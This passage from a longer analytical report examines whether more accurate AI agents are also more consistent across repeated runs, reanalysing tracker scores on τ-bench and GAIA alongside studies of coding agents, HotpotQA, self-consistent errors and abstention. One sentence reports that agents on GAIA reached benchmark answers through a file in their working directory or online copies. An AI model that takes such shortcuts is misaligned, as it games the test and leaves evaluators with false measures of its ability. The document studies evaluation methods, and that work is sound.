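The raw scores on Princeton's tracker show no clear link between accuracy and consistency. In June 2026, its page *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* listed results for 13 agents on 26 airline customer-service tasks. The table shows four of these agents, and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

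| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 0.77 | 6 | 0.09–0.14 |
| 80.8% | 0.65 | 9 | 0.14–0.21 |
| 65.4% | 0.31 | 18 | 0.28–0.42 |
| 32.1% | 0.69 | 8 | 0.21 |

These scores fit the uncorrected formula, in which each score is the share of tasks where every run got the same result. When a task's five runs have mixed results, four to six of the ten pairs of runs disagree, which gives the ranges for S.

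The agent with a 32.1% pass rate looks steadier than the one at 80.8%, but it was apparently run only three times per task instead of five. With 26 tasks, five runs each would make 130 runs, and no number of passes out of 130 rounds to 32.1%. Three runs each would make 78, and 25 passes out of 78 is 32.1%. A task is more likely to get the same result every time when it is run only three times. When the results are mixed, two of the three pairs of runs disagree. That puts the agent's S at about 0.21, near the top of the range for the agent at 80.8%.

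The tracker's *Benchmark* page for the full set of 50 airline tasks has the same problem. In August 2026, its least accurate agent (21.3%) had the highest outcome consistency (0.72). That accuracy also fits three runs per task and implies an S of 0.19. An agent with 58.4% accuracy had a lower outcome consistency (0.68) and an S between 0.13 and 0.19.

On GAIA, the June scores were just as scattered. According to *Consistency on GAIA*, agents with accuracies of 20.0%, 42.6%, 71.5% and 74.7% scored 0.72, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.64. These figures need extra caution because Princeton University later found that agents could reach the GAIA answers through a file in their working directory or online copies of the benchmark. An agent that found the answers on only some runs would gain accuracy and also vary more between runs.

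The corrected formula allows a fairer comparison. On the 26 airline tasks, the tracker's pages *GPT-5.2* and *Claude 3 Haiku* give similar outcome consistency, 0.80 and 0.76. But GPT-5.2 passes 60.3% of runs and Claude 3 Haiku 20.5%. These figures fit three runs per task, with six mixed tasks for GPT-5.2 and seven for Claude 3 Haiku. S would then be 0.15 for GPT-5.2 and 0.18 for Claude 3 Haiku, and relative variation would be 0.32 and 0.55. Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency is close to GPT-5.2's mainly because it fails so often.

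The full list of 15 agents, as it stood in November 2026, follows the same pattern. Its figures combine both benchmarks.

| Accuracy | Agents | Average outcome consistency | Average relative variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.6–80.0% | 4 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 44.2–71.1% | 8 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 16.7–27.9% | 3 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Outcome consistency is lowest in the middle group, as expected from the arithmetic. Relative variation falls as accuracy rises (the correlation is about −0.64), so the most accurate agents are steadier than their accuracy alone would make them. This moderately supports the idea that capability and consistency go together. The calculation is rough because it treats the two benchmarks as one and assumes that every agent had the same number of runs. The agents also differ in age, developer and settings.

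The tracker's newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all older than GPT-6 Astra. Princeton reports that they are noticeably more accurate than earlier models but that their reliability has improved much more slowly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Princeton's reliability score also covers robustness and predictability, so this finding isn't about consistency alone. Some of the lag in outcome consistency is unavoidable. If an agent's relative variation stayed at 0.35 while its accuracy rose from 20% to 80%, its outcome consistency would fall from 0.78 to 0.65 at 50% accuracy, then return to 0.78. A flat trend in that score can therefore accompany large gains in ability and doesn't show that developers have neglected consistency.

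In *New Paper*, an essay on the February results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability, though improving more slowly than accuracy, isn't necessarily improving slowly. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt it will, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. They also think that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern.

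The tracker's *Key Findings* page adds that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and attributes this to larger models having more solution paths to choose from. This is plausible for consistency in the order of an agent's actions, but a simpler explanation for consistent outcomes is that smaller models fail more often. The page doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Coding agents and the problem of rankings

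*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reports a small test on SWE-bench Verified in which more accurate models also seemed more consistent. On ten tasks from one software project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 58% of the bugs, GPT-5 fixed 32% and a Llama model fixed 4%. The number of steps per run varied least for Claude and most for Llama. However, with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

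The link between capability and consistency was weaker in a larger test. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from five projects. Step variation is the coefficient of variation of the number of steps. Patch similarity compares the code changes an agent submits on different runs of the same task.

| Model | Bugs fixed | Step variation | Patch similarity |
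|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 17.7% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 44.9% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 30.3% | 0.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 58.1% | 0.31 |

Gemini fixed more bugs than GPT-5, but its runs varied more in length. The gap in bugs fixed is within the margin of error, so the new ranking doesn't disprove a link between capability and consistency either.

The choice of measure matters more, since Claude is the steadiest model by number of steps and the least steady by similarity of patches. The paper's text describes Claude as the most consistent in its patches, which contradicts its table. Across all combinations of model and task, variation in the number of steps had almost no correlation with differences in the patches. Two different patches can fix the same bug, so Claude's low similarity is not necessarily a fault.

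Neither measure is S, but Mehta also gives the share of bugs that at least one of three runs fixed (74% for Claude and 58% for GPT-5). Together with the other published counts, these figures put S at roughly 0.10–0.12 for Claude and 0.16–0.23 for GPT-5. Their ceilings are nearly equal, at 0.45 and 0.49, so the more accurate model was also steadier, though this compares only two models.

### Does agreement on a question predict a right answer?

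Even if more capable models aren't more consistent overall, a given model might be more consistent on the questions it gets right. Agreement between a model's repeated answers doesn't guarantee that they are correct, because a model can repeat wrong answers as consistently as right ones. Agreement predicts correctness only if the model is consistently right on more questions than it is consistently wrong on.

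Mehta tested this on 200 questions from HotpotQA, where an agent has to combine facts from two of ten paragraphs. Four models answered each question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. The agents could search for a title, retrieve a text or give an answer. Mehta counted the distinct sequences of actions for each question, then compared accuracy on questions with one or two sequences to accuracy on questions with four or more.

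The last column of the table adjusts for difficulty. Mehta sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard by the average accuracy of all four models. The adjusted figure is the average of the gaps within each group, weighted by the number of questions in the group.

| Model | Accuracy with at most two sequences | Accuracy with four or more | Gap in points | Gap adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
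| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 33 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 18 | 7 |

Question difficulty explains most of the link between inconsistency and failure for every model, and all of it for Claude, because hard questions make agents both less consistent and more likely to fail. Mehta reached a similar result using difficulty as a continuous measure. The association remained clear for Gemini, was weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude.

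The adjustment for difficulty could be too weak or too strong. The three groups are broad, so difficulty still varies within each one, which inflates the remaining gap. But each model's own results also count towards the difficulty measure, so adjusting for it removes some of the effect under study. A better measure would use only the other models' results.

On the hard questions, the relation reversed for three of the four models, which were less accurate when they were consistent. The grader marked 52 of the 61 consistent cases wrong, but about 30% of those 52 were right answers in a different form, such as "Kelly Osbourne" where the key had "Kelly Lee Osbourne". Under a more lenient grading rule, all four models were more accurate when they were consistent.

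A small experiment with 20 of the questions shows that consistency can change while accuracy stays about the same. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the average number of distinct sequences over five runs from 3.3 to 2.3 for Llama and from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini. No model's accuracy changed by more than two percentage points.

Settings can also distort comparisons between models. At first, Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same actions in more than 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7, because the service ignored that setting unless Mehta also changed another sampling option. Without that correction, Gemini 3 Pro, the least accurate of the four models, would have looked by far the most consistent. The accuracy ranking also changed in 29.3% of the evaluations that Mehta simulated with one run per question.

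### Errors that survive as models grow

Models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer, which limits how much agreement can reveal, and larger models don't seem to make fewer of these self-consistent errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. They took each model's answer at temperature 0. If it was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and counted the error as self-consistent only if all 15 meant the same thing as the first.

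As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a growing share of all errors. Suppose a small model makes 30 errors in 100 questions and repeats eight every time, while a larger one makes 12 and also repeats eight. Disagreement between samples could flag 22 of the small model's 30 errors but only four of the larger model's 12. The larger model is more accurate and more consistent, but asking it again is less likely to expose a mistake.

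Mehta's agents fit this pattern. Claude behaved consistently on 61% of the questions where its most common answer was wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. The frontier models' repeated mistakes on law school admission questions, described earlier, also fit the pattern.

Methods that look for disagreement were no better than chance at finding self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is chance. A method that measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This failure was almost inevitable, because the researchers selected the self-consistent errors for having no such variation.

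Classifiers trained on the models' internal states still scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when they were trained and tested on the same set of questions. This suggests that the internal states contain some information about whether a repeated answer is wrong. Adding a classifier trained on a second model's internal states raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.93. A second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

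Coding agents may share more of their mistakes. In *Confident and Wrong*, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs of 19 tasks and never fixed the bug. Llama 4 did the same on 33 tasks. Of the tasks that at least one of these two models failed this way, both failed 49%. On seven tasks, at least three of the four models failed this way. This suggests that a second model is a weaker safeguard when the problem report itself is misleading, though it doesn't prove that the models wrote the same wrong patches.

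In one case, the right fix was to remove four lines of code that converted data to another type. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it, and GPT-5 misread the report in the same way. Mehta also found that failed patches for the same task resembled one another much more than patches for different tasks did. That baseline is too easy to beat, since any two attempts at the same bug will edit similar code, but the patches from these repeated failures also resembled one another more than other failed patches did.

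### Using agreement to withhold or repair answers

If disagreement is a sign of errors, a system could refuse to answer when its runs conflict. Mehta simulated this by accepting an answer only if three runs agreed. For Claude, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 87.8%, but the system answered only 61.8% of the questions. GPT-5 and Llama improved by similar or larger amounts, while Gemini gained about one point.

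Per 100 questions, this filter removes about 11 of Claude's wrong answers and 27 of its right ones, so a single run would have been right on about 71% of the questions it filters out. Withholding these answers makes sense if a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer, or if a person can handle those questions cheaply.

Repairing answers is harder than withholding them. Majority voting over three runs improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points in Mehta's data. Sethi explains why a good warning signal may not help. Suppose a system replaces its answer on a share t of questions. Of those answers, a share e are wrong. The replacement fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share h of the right ones. Then:

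change in accuracy = t × (e × f − (1 − e) × h)

On the questions where Claude's three runs disagreed, about 29% of its answers were wrong (e ≈ 0.29). Replacing those answers would raise accuracy only if the share of wrong answers corrected were more than about 2.5 times the share of right answers made wrong.

In an extreme example from Sethi's own experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, attempted 30 household tasks in a text-based game. Agreement between reworded prompts distinguished successful from failed attempts almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. Yet the system that acted on this signal succeeded on the same 11 tasks as the model alone and made more than four times as many calls.

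Testing such repairs becomes harder as models improve, because a system that only corrects wrong answers can't change more results than there are errors. In a separate set of 60 mathematics problems, the model made four errors, but the significance test needed at least six changed results, so even a perfect repair method could not have produced a significant result. Sethi recommends counting the errors before running the comparison and reporting how often the system replaced an answer.

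### Are more consistent models more prone to mistakes?

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) found that more consistent models made more mistakes, but it didn't measure D, because it compared a model's responses to two different prompts. The model first produces something with a stated property, then judges whether its own output has that property. For example, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. It is consistent if it picks "none of the above".

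The researchers also repeated 200 of these tests five times with identical prompts. On average, 92.3% of a test's results matched its most common result. Two repeats of the same test therefore gave different results 12% to 15% of the time, so some of the apparent inconsistency between the two roles is ordinary variation between runs.

They then compared ten models' consistency with how often each model reproduced clinical errors that physicians had confirmed. After adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions, they found that a model with 0.2 higher consistency (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) had about 25% higher odds of repeating a confirmed error.

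This association exists only between models. The data contain 440 combinations of model and medical concept, but the association almost vanishes when the analysis compares each model only with itself (p = 0.66). The evidence therefore comes from differences among ten models, which also vary in many other ways. It gives no reason to expect that making a particular model more consistent would make it more dangerous.

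An alternative explanation is that some models tend to approve whatever they read. Such a model would endorse its own output and look consistent, and it might also miss omissions in medical advice. The most influential test fits this explanation because the model has to write an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judge it. Leaving that test out weakened the association substantially. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate this tendency to approve from consistency.

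In the betting experiment described earlier, Pal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy was also a poor guide to how closely its bets followed its stated beliefs. In some cases, models whose stated probabilities were better calibrated followed them less closely when betting. Most of the models bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin toss, so the mismatch wasn't due to a general inability to bet.

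One weakness of the experiment is that the models stated their beliefs before seeing the market odds, which came with the instruction to bet. A sensible forecaster might change its estimate after seeing the odds. The prompt told the models to bet according to their beliefs, but it didn't stop them from revising those beliefs first.

Stronger models also did no better in two other tests in the same paper. In the first, models estimated a patient's risk of diabetes and then received more data. The small Llama 3.1 8B came closest to revising its estimate by the rules of probability. In the second, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should give way more readily on answers it was less confident about. GPT-4o mini did this slightly better than GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did it better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. All seven models in the paper are now old. These tests also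 compare responses to different prompts, so they can't show whether stronger models contradict themselves less on identical input.

### What would a decisive test look like?

The studies above use different designs, and each design can support only certain conclusions.

| Design | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Different models on the same tasks | Princeton University | Whether more accurate models also tend to be steadier |
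| Different questions for one model | Mehta, on HotpotQA | Whether disagreement warns of an error |
| One model at different temperatures | Mehta, on 20 questions | Whether consistency can change while accuracy stays the same |
| Different sizes within model families | Tan and colleagues | Which kinds of error become rarer as models grow |
| Different prompts about the same matter | Mancoridis and Hitzig | Whether a model's outputs fit together |

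To test whether capability itself makes models more consistent, researchers would need to compare a weaker and a stronger model on the same decisions, with the same harness, temperature and effort setting. Ideally, both models would come from one family, so that they differ mainly in size or amount of training.

The models would also need equal accuracy, which is difficult to arrange because the stronger one will usually score higher on the same spots. Giving it less time to reason would lower its accuracy but could also change its consistency. It would be better to pick a subset from a large pool of spots so that both models average the same accuracy, such as 70%. The researchers should choose the subset using one batch of runs and measure consistency on a fresh batch. Otherwise, some spots would be chosen because of lucky or unlucky runs, and the models' accuracies would differ again on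 new runs.

The comparison must match models on their average pass rate over the subset, not on their pass rate at each spot. S depends only on the pass rate at each spot, so two models that match on every spot have the same S by definition. S can differ when only the averages match, as it does for the two 70% agents described earlier. D can differ even when the pass rates match on every spot, because it also counts changes from one wrong action to another.

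A subset chosen this way will contain spots that are unusually hard for the stronger model or unusually easy for the weaker one. Repeating the comparison at several levels of accuracy would show whether the result depends on that choice. With five runs of each model on 500 matched spots (5,000 runs in total), researchers could reliably detect a difference in D of about 0.04. This assumes that disagreement is spread as in the earlier example, where a model splits evenly on a fifth of the spots. None of the studies above matches models in this way.
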